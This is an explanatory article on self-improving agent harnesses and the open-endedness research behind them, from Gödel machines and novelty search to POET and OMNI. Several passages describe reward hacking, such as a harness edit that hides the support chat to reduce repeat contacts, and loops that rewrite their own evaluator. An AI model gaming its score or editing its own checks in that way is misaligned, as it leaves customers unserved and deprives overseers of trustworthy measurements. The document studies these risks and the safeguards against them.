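# Self-improving agent harnesses that rewrite their own evaluation objective, and the open-endedness research behind them

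## What a self-improving harness is and which parts of it can change

An agent harness is the software that surrounds a language model and makes it an agent, a program that works on a task over many steps. The language model, called the base model, only turns text into more text by itself. The harness supplies everything else: the standing instructions (prompts), the memory of earlier steps, the tools, the control flow that determines when to call the model again and when to stop, and the checks on the result. Many researchers call it a scaffold. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair, $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the model's numerical weights and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold. In a self-improving harness, $\Sigma$ changes based on records of the agent's own runs, while $\theta$ usually stays the same.

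Editing a harness is quicker than retraining a model and easier to undo, and it can greatly improve performance. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 40 software bugs with a 142-line starting harness, and it fixed 2. After an automated loop rewrote parts of the harness, the same model fixed 16 and used less than half as much text per task. Forty bugs from two Python projects is a small sample, and the starting harness was very bare, so an eightfold gain is probably not typical.

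Programs that rewrite themselves are much older than language models. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, modified its own rules of thumb, but according to Ren and colleagues, it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and discard the bad ones. Most current systems replace the user with an automatic score. A few now rewrite the score as well, which makes it hard to tell whether a higher score means the agents have improved.

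### An agent that answers customers

Suppose a meal delivery company puts an agent on its support chat. A customer writes that half an order never arrived. The harness sends the message and the refund policy to the base model, which returns a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A few rounds later the agent issues a refund, sends a confirmation and closes the conversation.

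The harness also logs actions, tool outputs, errors, costs, scores and customer feedback. This data is called the agent's telemetry, and the record of a single run is called a trace.

The company is invented, but agents like this exist. *CARE* (2026) describes one that handles after-sales service for a food-delivery platform in seven regions, with tools for order lookup, compensation, refunds and handoff to human staff. (That project also improves the model itself, so it goes further than harness editing.)

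To improve the agent, the company needs a rule for deciding which version is better. This rule is the evaluation objective, usually called the fitness function in evolutionary search. The evaluator is the program, test suite or model that applies the rule and returns a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches an evaluator for a refund request. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns, and that the ticket and the refund have the right status. A second language model grades the tone and the clarity of the explanation. The status check is needed because a trace can end with the agent saying it made a booking when the database contains none.

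The delivery company starts with a simpler evaluation, which scores a conversation 1 if the database contains the correct refund and a closed ticket, and 0 otherwise.

The evaluator is separate from the checks inside the harness. The agent may test its own work before it stops, but those tests are part of the agent, and the loop can rewrite them.

### The basic loop

The loop has six steps: run, record, diagnose, propose an edit, test it, keep or discard it.

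The harness first handles a batch of requests, real or simulated, and logs them. Then a program, normally a language model with access to the log, looks for failures with a common cause. For example, it might find that in 40 of 500 conversations the agent promised a refund and closed the ticket before the payment tool had responded. A single such case could be a random slip, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that a loop which reacts to single failures adds overly specific rules, including some for failures that never really happened, until the instructions become long and contradictory. They also distinguish harness faults from model limits. The harness is at fault if the model's reasoning contains the right fix but the run still fails because a tool rejected the format. If every tool works and every retry still gets the substance wrong, the limit is in the model and the loop should leave the harness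 alone.

The proposed edit might be a new instruction in the prompt never to close a ticket before the payment clears, or a few lines of code that block closing until the payment tool has confirmed. Code seems safer. When Shah and Kathrotia's loop could write only text rules, its opening rule forbade the agent to finish with an empty or untested change. On the project the loop had not trained on, the share of runs that ended unverified still rose from 15% to 30%. With only 20 tasks, the increase could be noise, but the rule did not stop the behaviour.

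Next, the edited harness handles a set of test requests, the evaluator scores it, and the loop compares the score with the current version's. Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* describes much the same cycle for developers and adds a rule that whatever proposes a fix must not grade it.

Some loops keep only the best version so far, while others keep an archive of earlier agents or tasks from which the search can branch again. These loops store weak versions because one may be a stepping stone, an intermediate result that scores poorly now but leads to something better later. For example, a version of the support agent that writes careful notes on every courier might be slow and score badly this month, but three edits later those notes might let its descendant spot a lost order before the customer complains.

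### The loop as an optimisation problem

Shah and Kathrotia write the aim of such a loop as follows:

$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; \tau \sim P(\cdot \mid x;\, M_\theta,\, h)}\,[R_x(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le B_{\text{tok}}, \quad \mathcal{G}_{\text{val}}(h, h_0) = 1$$

In the formula, $h$ is a harness, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all harnesses the loop could write. Each harness has four parts: context and memory, control, the interface to tools, and verification. $M_\theta$ is the base model, with its weights $\theta$ frozen. A task $x$, here one customer request, is drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The trace $\tau$ is a random draw from $P(\cdot \mid x; M_\theta, h)$, because the same model in the same harness can handle the same request differently each time. $R_x(\tau)$ is the evaluator's score for the trace,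 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The first part of the formula is therefore the success rate, and the goal is to find the harness that maximizes it.

Two constraints limit the search. $C(\tau)$ is the number of tokens (word fragments a language model reads and writes) in a run, and its average must not exceed the budget $B_{\text{tok}}$. The acceptance gate $\mathcal{G}_{\text{val}}(h, h_0)$ compares the candidate with the starting harness $h_0$. It equals 1 only if the edited code runs and the candidate does at least as well as $h_0$ on a separate set of validation tasks.

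The loop can't measure the success rate over all future requests, so it estimates it from a few tasks. Shah and Kathrotia used 12 tasks for development and 8 for validation at the gate. One proposed edit raised the agent's limit from 12 turns to 18. Success rose sharply on the development tasks but fell on the validation tasks, token use went over the cap of 110,000, and the gate rejected the edit. For comparison, they also let a loop rewrite all four parts at once with no gate or budget. With the original model, that harness fixed 17 of the 40 test bugs and the gated one fixed 16, but the ungated harness used almost ten times as many tokens. With a stronger model, the gated harness fixed 15 bugs and the ungated one fixed 12.

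The formula maximizes over $h$ alone. The evaluator $R_x$ is fixed, and Shah and Kathrotia want it kept in read-only storage that the agent cannot reach. The formula does not include the procedure that searches for a better $h$. But the evaluator and the search procedure are also software, and a loop can edit them.

### Three things a loop can edit

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, have a notation with room for all of this:

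$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\big(X^{(k)};\, \Phi^{(k)}\big)$$

$X$ is the thing under improvement, $\mathcal{I}$ the mechanism that makes the improvements, $\Phi$ the feedback that guides it, and $k$ the version number. All three carry a version number, so all three can change from round to round. (Their $\mathcal{I}$ also covers the evaluation and selection of candidates. It is cleaner to keep the evaluation objective apart from the procedure that proposes edits, since changing one has quite different effects from changing the other.)

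The code that blocks closing a ticket before the payment clears is an edit to the task harness. Customers notice the difference immediately. The scoring rule hasn't changed, so if the success rate on comparable requests rises from 78% to 84%, the company can treat that as an improvement, allowing for chance.

**The procedure that proposes edits.** Suppose the diagnosing program reads 20 random failures each round and keeps finding the same problem with late couriers. The loop rewrites that program so that it groups failures by cause and keeps a list of patches that have already failed. The edit has no immediate effect on customers, but if it is a good one, later rounds produce better patches. Researchers call the part that edits agents the meta agent and the part that does the work the task agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put both into a single editable program.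 Over its runs, with the evaluation fixed throughout, the meta agent acquired a persistent memory and a way of tracking performance that nobody had written for it.

**The evaluation objective.** After some months the support agent closes nearly every ticket with a correct refund, but many of the customers in the log contact support again within days about the same problem. The agent refunded the missing meal but left the wrong address in the customer's account, so the next meal went missing too. The loop therefore adds a condition to the score that the customer must not contact support again about the same problem within a week. The new verdict is $R'_x = R_x \cdot N_x$, where $N_x$ is 1 if there was no repeat contact and 0 if there was. Call centres have long tracked something similar called first-contact resolution, which Microsoft's *ai agent performance measurement* (2026) defines as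 solving the issue without a callback, transfer or follow-up.

### Why a new objective breaks the comparison

The new condition changes what "better" means. Take two versions of the support harness, each with 100 conversations in the log (the figures are made up):

| Harness | Correct refund, ticket closed | Of these, customer back within a week | Old score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
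| A | 80 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| B | 76 | 8 | 76 | 68 |

The loop keeps A and discards B under the old rule, but B is the better harness under the new one, even though neither harness has changed. If the next version, C, scores 72 under the new rule, it beats both of them, but a chart of all the scores on one axis would show C well below A's old score of 80.

The same thing happens on real benchmarks when their maintainers revise the grading. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) regraded saved runs from τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, under newer rules. In the airline part, the maintainers had changed the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks, which flipped 77 of 800 verdicts, changed individual models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points, and made two models swap places. In the banking part, even a correct and announced fix to the grading moved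 one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A different grader can also change the scores but not the ranking. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from a different model family ranked the agents in the same order as the original grader but scored them about 11.5 points higher. Telling these kinds of shift apart requires regrading the old runs. People made these revisions occasionally, but a loop that edits its own objective can cause similar shifts in scores and rankings every few rounds.

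One remedy is to rescore the old traces. The delivery company can do that if its log links each chat to a customer, although the newest version's score always comes a week later. The other remedy is to discard the old scores. The system in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) does this whenever a new evaluator takes over, because keeping the old records would "mix evidence from two utilities". In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), one of the researchers explains why the evaluator is allowed to change: "The test does not merely measure progress, it defines it". The system is an example of co-evolution, a kind of search in which agents and their evaluators, or agents and their tasks, change in response to each other.

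### Proxies, anchors and held-out sets

The company wants its customers' problems solved. It cannot observe that directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the real goal. "No repeat contact within a week" is a better proxy than "ticket closed", but customers who give up and delete the app also make no repeat contact.

Proxies of this sort are already in use. SparrowDesk, a vendor of support software, counts a conversation as resolved, and bills for it, if the customer leaves without replying and stays silent for 24 hours. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes a support agent that revises its own knowledge base from its conversations; an answer counts as correct if the discussion moves on from the topic. *CARE* relies mainly on the share of 4- and 5-star ratings, which leaves out everyone who gave no rating. Each of these is a reasonable rough measure, but when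 a loop optimizes one of them for many rounds, some edits raise the score without serving its purpose, which is called reward hacking. For example, a harness edit that made the support chat harder to find a second time would reduce repeat contacts without solving more customers' problems.

If the loop can also rewrite the proxy, the changing evaluator has to be checked against something the loop can't change. An anchor is a fixed set of examples with trusted answers that serves this purpose. The delivery company could have experienced staff read 50 old conversations and mark each as solved or unsolved. A new scoring rule would replace the old one only if it agreed better with those marks. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolved a metric against a ten-item anchor and audited it on a second anchor that the search never read. Without the anchor guards, the metric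 became a detector that found nothing of substance.

Researchers use an anchor to test the evaluator and a held-out set to test the agent. A held-out set contains tasks that the loop never uses to propose or select changes, saved for the final measurement. Iacob and colleagues divide every dataset into training tasks that inform the edits, validation tasks for choosing among agents and evaluators, and test tasks that are not used in the search. Some authors also call validation tasks "held-out", which can be misleading because a loop that tries a hundred candidates on the same eight validation tasks will find a few that pass by luck. Only tasks the loop has never used for selection can expose those candidates.

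Using a held-out set still assumes that someone knows in advance what the agent should be good at. An older line of research, on open-endedness, doesn't make this assumption. It studies processes that keep producing new and learnable things without a fixed final goal. Recent systems in this field often replace the goal with a model of interestingness, a language model used to judge whether a new task is worthwhile and different from earlier ones.

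## Search without a fixed goal, 2003 to 2020

Harnesses that rewrite themselves draw on two separate bodies of research. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a program should rewrite part of itself once it has a proof that the rewrite helps. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley asked whether evolutionary search, in which a computer repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, needs a goal at all. Years later, a coding agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine combined self-rewriting with an evolutionary archive.

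### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that runs a problem solver and a proof searcher side by side. The problem solver interacts with the outside world while the proof searcher looks for rewrites of any part of the program's code, including the proof searcher itself.

The program starts with a list of axioms. They describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever its designers know about the environment, the program's own initial code, and a utility function, which is the machine's evaluation objective. Typically the utility is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

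$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, including its software, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the last step. $E_\mu$ is an average over the ways the environment might react.

The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. It runs a rewrite only when a proof ends in a theorem of this form:

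$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. The left side is the utility if the machine sets this bit to 1 at time $t_1$ and switches to the rewrite. The right side is the utility if the bit stays 0 and the old program keeps running. The old program would continue searching, so the right side already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber derives a global optimality theorem from this, which states that if the axioms are consistent, making an accepted change has higher utility than waiting for another one.

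A Gödel machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the new function is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber argues that this rule stops the machine from adopting a "bogus" function that promises huge rewards soon, because the proof has to use the present function. The same rule also keeps the machine from correcting a poor objective that its designers chose at the start. If the delivery company's support agent were a Gödel machine whose utility counted closed tickets, it would never switch to counting solved problems unless it could prove that the switch would close more tickets.

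Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits all such machines. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore changes it cannot prove to be improvements. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for its time and memory.

A more practical problem is how long the initial search takes. The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each program $w$ a share of time in proportion to a probability $P(w)$. If $w$ alone would need $f$ steps, the whole search needs on the order of $f/P(w)$ steps. One of Schmidhuber's choices is $P(w) = K^{-l(w)}$, where $K$ is the number of possible instructions and $l(w)$ is the length of the program. With ten possible instructions and a program 20 instructions long, the search is slower by a factor of $10^{20}$. Schmidhuber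 points out that this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the task and that the machine may later speed up its own searcher. But the machine can do that only after it finds a first useful proof.

For an agent harness, I would expect the axioms to be the worst obstacle.

Nobody has axioms for how customers react to an apology, or for how a language model's output changes when one sentence of its prompt does. Without such axioms, no theorem prover can prove that a new prompt is better. Schmidhuber does allow for uncertainty, since the axioms can include probability theory and the proofs can concern expected values. But his example of an easy proof is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine, and few useful harness edits are that clear-cut.

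Schmidhuber had earlier used a weaker test, the success-story algorithm, which measured the reward that followed each self-modification and undid those that had not increased the rate of reward. Today's harness loops are closer to this than to the Gödel machine, because they run the edited version and measure its score. Measurement needs no axioms, but a loop that keeps only the best-scoring version discards others that might have led to better ones.

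### Novelty search

Researchers in evolutionary computation had identified this weakness long before and called it deception. Lehman and Stanley illustrate it with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you must first push them together, which seems to make things worse. A score based on the distance between the fingers would reward pulling instead.

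Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed to drop the score for progress altogether, and Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, gave the full account. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each with a fitness function, and lets the best scorers produce slightly altered offspring. Novelty search changes only the score:

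1. Run each candidate and describe what it did in a few numbers, its behaviour. For a robot in a maze, this can simply be the place where it ends up.
2. Find the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Score the candidate by its mean distance to them.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, add the candidate to the archive.
5. Let the highest scorers reproduce, and repeat.

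The score in step 3 is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} dist(x, \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of $x$. Take $k = 3$ and two robots. One stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from its nearest neighbours and scores 2. The other stops 10, 12 and 14 metres from its own and scores 12, even if it is much further from the exit. The exit matters only for deciding when to stop the search. The archive keeps the population from drifting back to places it has already visited.

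Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot with six distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the exit. A small neural network steered the robot, and the NEAT algorithm evolved the network, starting simple and adding connections. The score was closeness to the exit at the end of the run in one condition, novelty of the end position with $k = 15$ in another, and a random number in a control. All other settings were the same.

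| Score used for selection | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, two outer walls removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to exit | 40 of 40 runs solved | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not run |

The hard maze has dead ends that finish near the exit. Scoring robots by their closeness to the exit rewards those that drive into these dead ends and eliminates those that set off along the true route, which initially leads away from the exit. On this maze, that method did no better than giving robots random scores. Novelty search needed an average of 35,109 trials when it succeeded, out of a limit of 250,000. On the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded, novelty search was about three times as fast as scoring by closeness.

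The second experiment is more persuasive, because dead ends in a maze can easily make a distance score misleading. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, with 50 runs per method. Controllers selected for distance travelled covered an average of 2.88 metres in 15 seconds, and those selected for novelty covered 4.04 metres. The best controllers covered 6.8 and 13.7 metres respectively. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance ended in gaits of fewer than four steps, probably because lunging forward and falling covers more distance than a clumsy first attempt at stepping.

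### Do objectives obstruct discovery?

Lehman and Stanley concluded from this that objective functions often fail to reward the stepping stones that lead to the objective. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the objective, the less useful the score is for deciding which way to go. Woolley (2012), in a dissertation that Stanley supervised, wrote that searchers expect the intermediate steps to look more and more like the goal, but often they don't.

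The claim holds in the enclosed maze and for the walking robot. Novelty search fails to help in the maze with two outer walls removed, shown in the last column of the table. There, a robot can earn a high novelty score by wandering off into empty space in a slightly different direction each time, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 when robots were rewarded for closeness to the exit.

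Mouret and Clune (2015) state in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that novelty search does not work well in very large behaviour spaces. Size can't be the whole explanation, because when Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, which gives a behaviour of 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the walled maze about as quickly. Novelty search seems to struggle when it is easy to be different without learning anything useful. Walls and physics make that hard in the maze, but a harness has no such barrier. A loop could reword a prompt forever and produce nothing but new wording, so pure novelty search would probably do badly.

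Novelty search also succeeds less often on harder mazes. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it succeeded 49 times on a medium maze, 48 on a hard one, 39 on a very hard one and 24 on an extremely hard one, even after the researchers tuned $k$ for each maze. Mazes remain a standard test, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses them to compare algorithms that ignore the objective.

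A designer who abandons the objective still has to decide which differences in behaviour count, and that choice also includes some knowledge of the goal. In the maze, the goal was to reach a particular place, and the novelty score compared robots by their positions. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, which treats robots in opposite corners as identical if they are equally far away, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

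Another reply is that the problem is relying on a single score, not having objectives. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) splits the maze into regions and treats the reward from each region as a separate objective. It uses lexicase selection, which goes through the objectives in random order and keeps only the best remaining candidates on each. A robot that is excellent in one unusual region can therefore become a parent even if its total reward is poor. With 16 and with 64 objectives, this beat MAP-Elites, the diversity method described below. The objectives still came from people who knew the maze, but the result weakens the case for abandoning objectives.

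Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better", and suggest using it to find a rough solution and then an ordinary objective to refine it. The evidence supports the limited claim that selecting by a single fixed score can discard the stepping stones to a goal when the route first leads away from it, and that keeping varied candidates helps if they vary in relevant ways.

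### MAP-Elites: one winner per cell

Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps a variety of candidates while still selecting for high scores. Lehman and Stanley had already compared making all kinds of candidates compete on one measure to racing butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers. Such a race would never find the fastest butterfly. MAP-Elites therefore divides the candidates into cells and makes them compete only within their own cell.

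The user picks a performance score and a few features of interest. For robot designs, the score might be speed and the features height and weight. Here is a small map of the fastest robots so far, in metres per second (the figures are made up):

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Short** | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **Medium height** | 1.5 | empty | 0.6 |
| **Tall** | empty | 0.8 | 0.3 |

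The algorithm first places some random designs on the map. Then it repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the design there, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. Suppose it picks the short, heavy robot, and the copy turns out heavy, of medium height, and runs at 0.7. The copy belongs in the cell on the right of the middle row, where it replaces a robot that runs at 0.6. Next, the algorithm copies the tall, heavy robot and gets a tall, light one that runs at only 0.2. An algorithm that kept only the fastest robots would discard this copy, because it is slower than everything else on the map, but here it stays because its cell is empty, and it may later become a parent.

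The map is both the population and the archive. Researchers call such methods quality diversity algorithms because they look for a large set of solutions, each good for its type.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", using connection length and network modularity as features. In 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells of the feature grid, and with better networks, than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling, and a version of novelty search with local competition. It also found the best single network, even though the ordinary algorithm selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune called their paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo all the experiments, so the exact margins are somewhat uncertain.

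They also traced the winners' ancestry. Most winners had parents in nearby cells, but the full ancestries of four randomly chosen winners passed through many different regions of the map. These four cases are direct evidence for stepping stones, because the ancestors of a good network often had quite different features, and a search confined to the final cell might never have found that network.

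The user still chooses the features, and the number of cells grows quickly as features are added. Dividing each feature into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two features and ten billion for ten. Once every cell is filled, the algorithm can only replace existing solutions with better ones.

### POET: tasks and agents in pairs

In all these experiments the researchers set the task. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that also invented tasks. They tested it with a two-legged walker on a two-dimensional obstacle course, where POET could change the kinds of obstacle and their difficulty.

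POET keeps a population of pairs, each with one course and one walker that trains on it. From time to time it copies a course and alters it slightly, for example by widening a gap. It then applies a minimal criterion, rejecting the new course if the available walkers cross it easily or make hardly any progress on it. Courses in between can join the population because a walker has something to learn there.

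POET also tries walkers on one another's courses. If a walker from another course does better than the current one, a copy of it takes over. For example, a walker on flat ground might learn to shuffle on its knees and then get stuck, because small changes to the shuffle only make it slower. A related walker on a course full of stumps has to stand upright to get over them. When POET tries that walker on the flat course, the upright gait may outrun the shuffle, even though training on the flat course alone would not have produced it.

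Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, describe how POET produced a varied population of specialist walkers over billions of simulation steps. Some solved courses that walkers trained directly on those courses could not. This supports the stepping-stone idea more strongly than the maze results do, because POET had to find the intermediate tasks itself.

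POET, however, can build only the obstacles its course description allows, and Hughes and colleagues expect it to stall once the walkers can cross every possible terrain. *Enhanced POET* (2020), by the same four researchers and three others, acknowledges that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimization. POET also changes only the courses, not the rule for scoring how well the walkers walk.

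### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

In 2019, Jeff Clune, who worked on both MAP-Elites and POET, turned these ideas into a research programme. He argued that most researchers follow a manual path to general AI, looking for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hoping to assemble them later. He proposed building an AI-generating algorithm instead, one that learns how to produce general AI. It would need ways to search for the learning system's architecture, search for its learning algorithm, and generate suitable training environments. POET is an early attempt at the last of these.

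He had two main arguments. The first was that in machine learning, learned components have tended to outperform hand-designed ones once there is enough computing power and data. The second was that Darwinian evolution, a simple process with no designer, produced human minds, which shows that such a process can produce intelligence. I think the first argument is better.

 Evolution shows that the approach can work but not that anyone can afford it, since it took billions of years and a whole planet.

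### What counts as open-ended

The word "open-ended" was loose in all of this work. Hughes and colleagues offer a definition that depends on an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which might be courses, programs or designs. The observer studies the artifacts up to time $t$ and then predicts a later one, $X_T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of that prediction. The system is novel if

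$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

which means that however much the observer has seen, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. It is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

which means that seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for that observer if it is both.

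Two television examples that are not open-ended show why both novelty and learnability are necessary. An observer watching pure static can learn the overall distribution of dots, but after that nothing new appears. If the television keeps switching to unrelated random channels, each one is new, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who observes it and for how long. A stream of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse, and familiar to an alien that knows far more about flight. Hughes and colleagues judge AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, to be open-ended for only about a month of training, after which the novelty levels off. A language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset. Hughes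 and colleagues allow, however, that such a model might recombine ideas endlessly if something outside it checked their validity.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability say nothing about getting better. An agent could keep producing new, learnable behaviour and never earn any more reward, much like a maze robot that stops in a slightly different spot each time. Their definition asks how much an agent must know to do well. They work with bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward that depends on an unknown parameter $\theta$. The bit-equivalent of a reward level $\rho$ is

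$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta; A)$$

where $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the mean reward of action $A$ and $\mathbb{I}(\theta; A)$ is the mutual information between the action and the parameter. In words, it is the least information about the environment with which one can choose actions that earn $\rho$ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first $T$ rounds, grows at least in proportion to $T$.

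Most textbook bandits fail this standard. With eight actions, three bits are always enough, because three yes-or-no answers can identify any one of them. A bandit with infinitely many actions also fails if their values are independent draws from the same distribution, because the average bit-equivalent then grows no faster than $\log T$.

Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that does pass. It has an endless row of switches, and the agent may turn on any finite number of them. Each switch has a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus noise. Only about 16% of the switches have a positive value and are worth turning on. Knowing one switch's value exactly adds about 0.08 to the reward per round on average, so gaining one more point per round requires learning the values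 of roughly twelve more switches, and there are always more to learn about.

Their results on how to search this environment resemble those from the open maze. Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on a random draw from the agent's current estimates, fails if it considers all the switches at once, because it turns on too many untested ones and its expected reward falls without limit. An agent that only ever considers the first $M$ switches stops improving. The method that works starts with a few switches and considers more over time. However, someone has to supply the schedule for adding switches, and the theory so far covers only bandits, not worlds like POET's, where an action changes what happens next.

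Neither definition covers a system that rewrites its own score. Zhu and Van Roy keep the reward function fixed. Hughes and colleagues require the observer's measure of error to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could ignore what the system produced and find open-endedness anywhere. That measure also determines what counts as interesting, since an artifact's interesting features are the ones the observer chooses to predict. The system therefore has no way to judge interestingness itself. Lehman and Stanley had left the same gap in 2011, when they noted that a robot could keep reaching new points in a maze forever without interesting anyone. Hughes and colleagues suggest filling it by putting a model of interestingness inside the system as a stand-in for the human observer.

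## Language models that invent tasks and write the reward, from 2023

POET could invent only obstacle courses. A language model that writes programs can describe almost any task, but most of those tasks are useless. Many are impossible for the agent, and many of the rest are trivial variations on something it can already do. For example, a household robot could spend years learning to lay the cutlery in slightly new arrangements. Each arrangement would be new and learnable, so tests for novelty and difficulty would not rule it out.

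Researchers have written many formulas for what is worth learning, and agents tend to exploit them. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, point out that an agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless solutions that differ only on the surface. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, review other formulas. If the formula favours whatever the agent has met least often, the agent ends up visiting everything equally often and stops learning. If it rewards prediction error, the agent gets stuck in front of a television showing static, which never becomes predictable. Rewarding only what the agent actually learns avoids the problem with static, but the agent can still pursue endless variations that differ only on the surface.

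### OMNI: learning progress plus a language model's judgement

In OMNI, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, instead of writing a formula for interestingness. Such models are trained on a great deal of text about what people find exciting or boring, so they may have learned the distinction without anyone defining it. OMNI combines this judgement with an existing measure, learning progress.

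Learning progress is the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. OMNI keeps two running averages for each task: $p_{recent}$, which follows the success rate closely, and $p_{gradual}$, a smoothed copy that lags behind. Its measure is

$$LP = |\,w(p_{recent}) - w(p_{gradual})\,|$$

where $w$ is a reweighting that magnifies differences at low success rates. A task that the agent always fails has no learning progress, and neither does one it mastered long ago. A task on which success has just risen from 10% to 30% has a lot. So does one on which success has fallen, because the agent may be forgetting it and need more practice.

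OMNI then prompts the language model with a description of the environment, the tasks the agent does well and the tasks to judge as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001. Suppose ten tasks show equal learning progress, and nine of them are "collect wood" with different quantities. Sampling by learning progress alone would give the tenth task, making a stone pickaxe, 10% of the training. If the model marks the other nine as boring, the pickaxe gets about 99%.

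The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 tasks from the game as interesting and added 90 boring ones, which were the same tasks with larger quantities. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting their behaviour to collect more reward. The second test used BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and the third used a simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent's success rate is at least 20% in the first two settings or 60% in the kitchen.

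| Setting | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen, unlimited tasks | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Most of the 82 Crafter tasks that OMNI's agent learned were boring ones, which it had hardly practised. Training on varied tasks apparently prepared it better to collect nine pieces of wood than practising wood collection did.

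The Crafter result is good evidence that filtering out repeats helps, but weaker evidence that a language model can judge what is interesting, because the researchers decided in advance which tasks were boring and GPT-3 only had to recognize repeats. It did this almost as well as an oracle built for comparison. The filter also handled two other kinds of filler task, combinations of tasks and the same task under another name.

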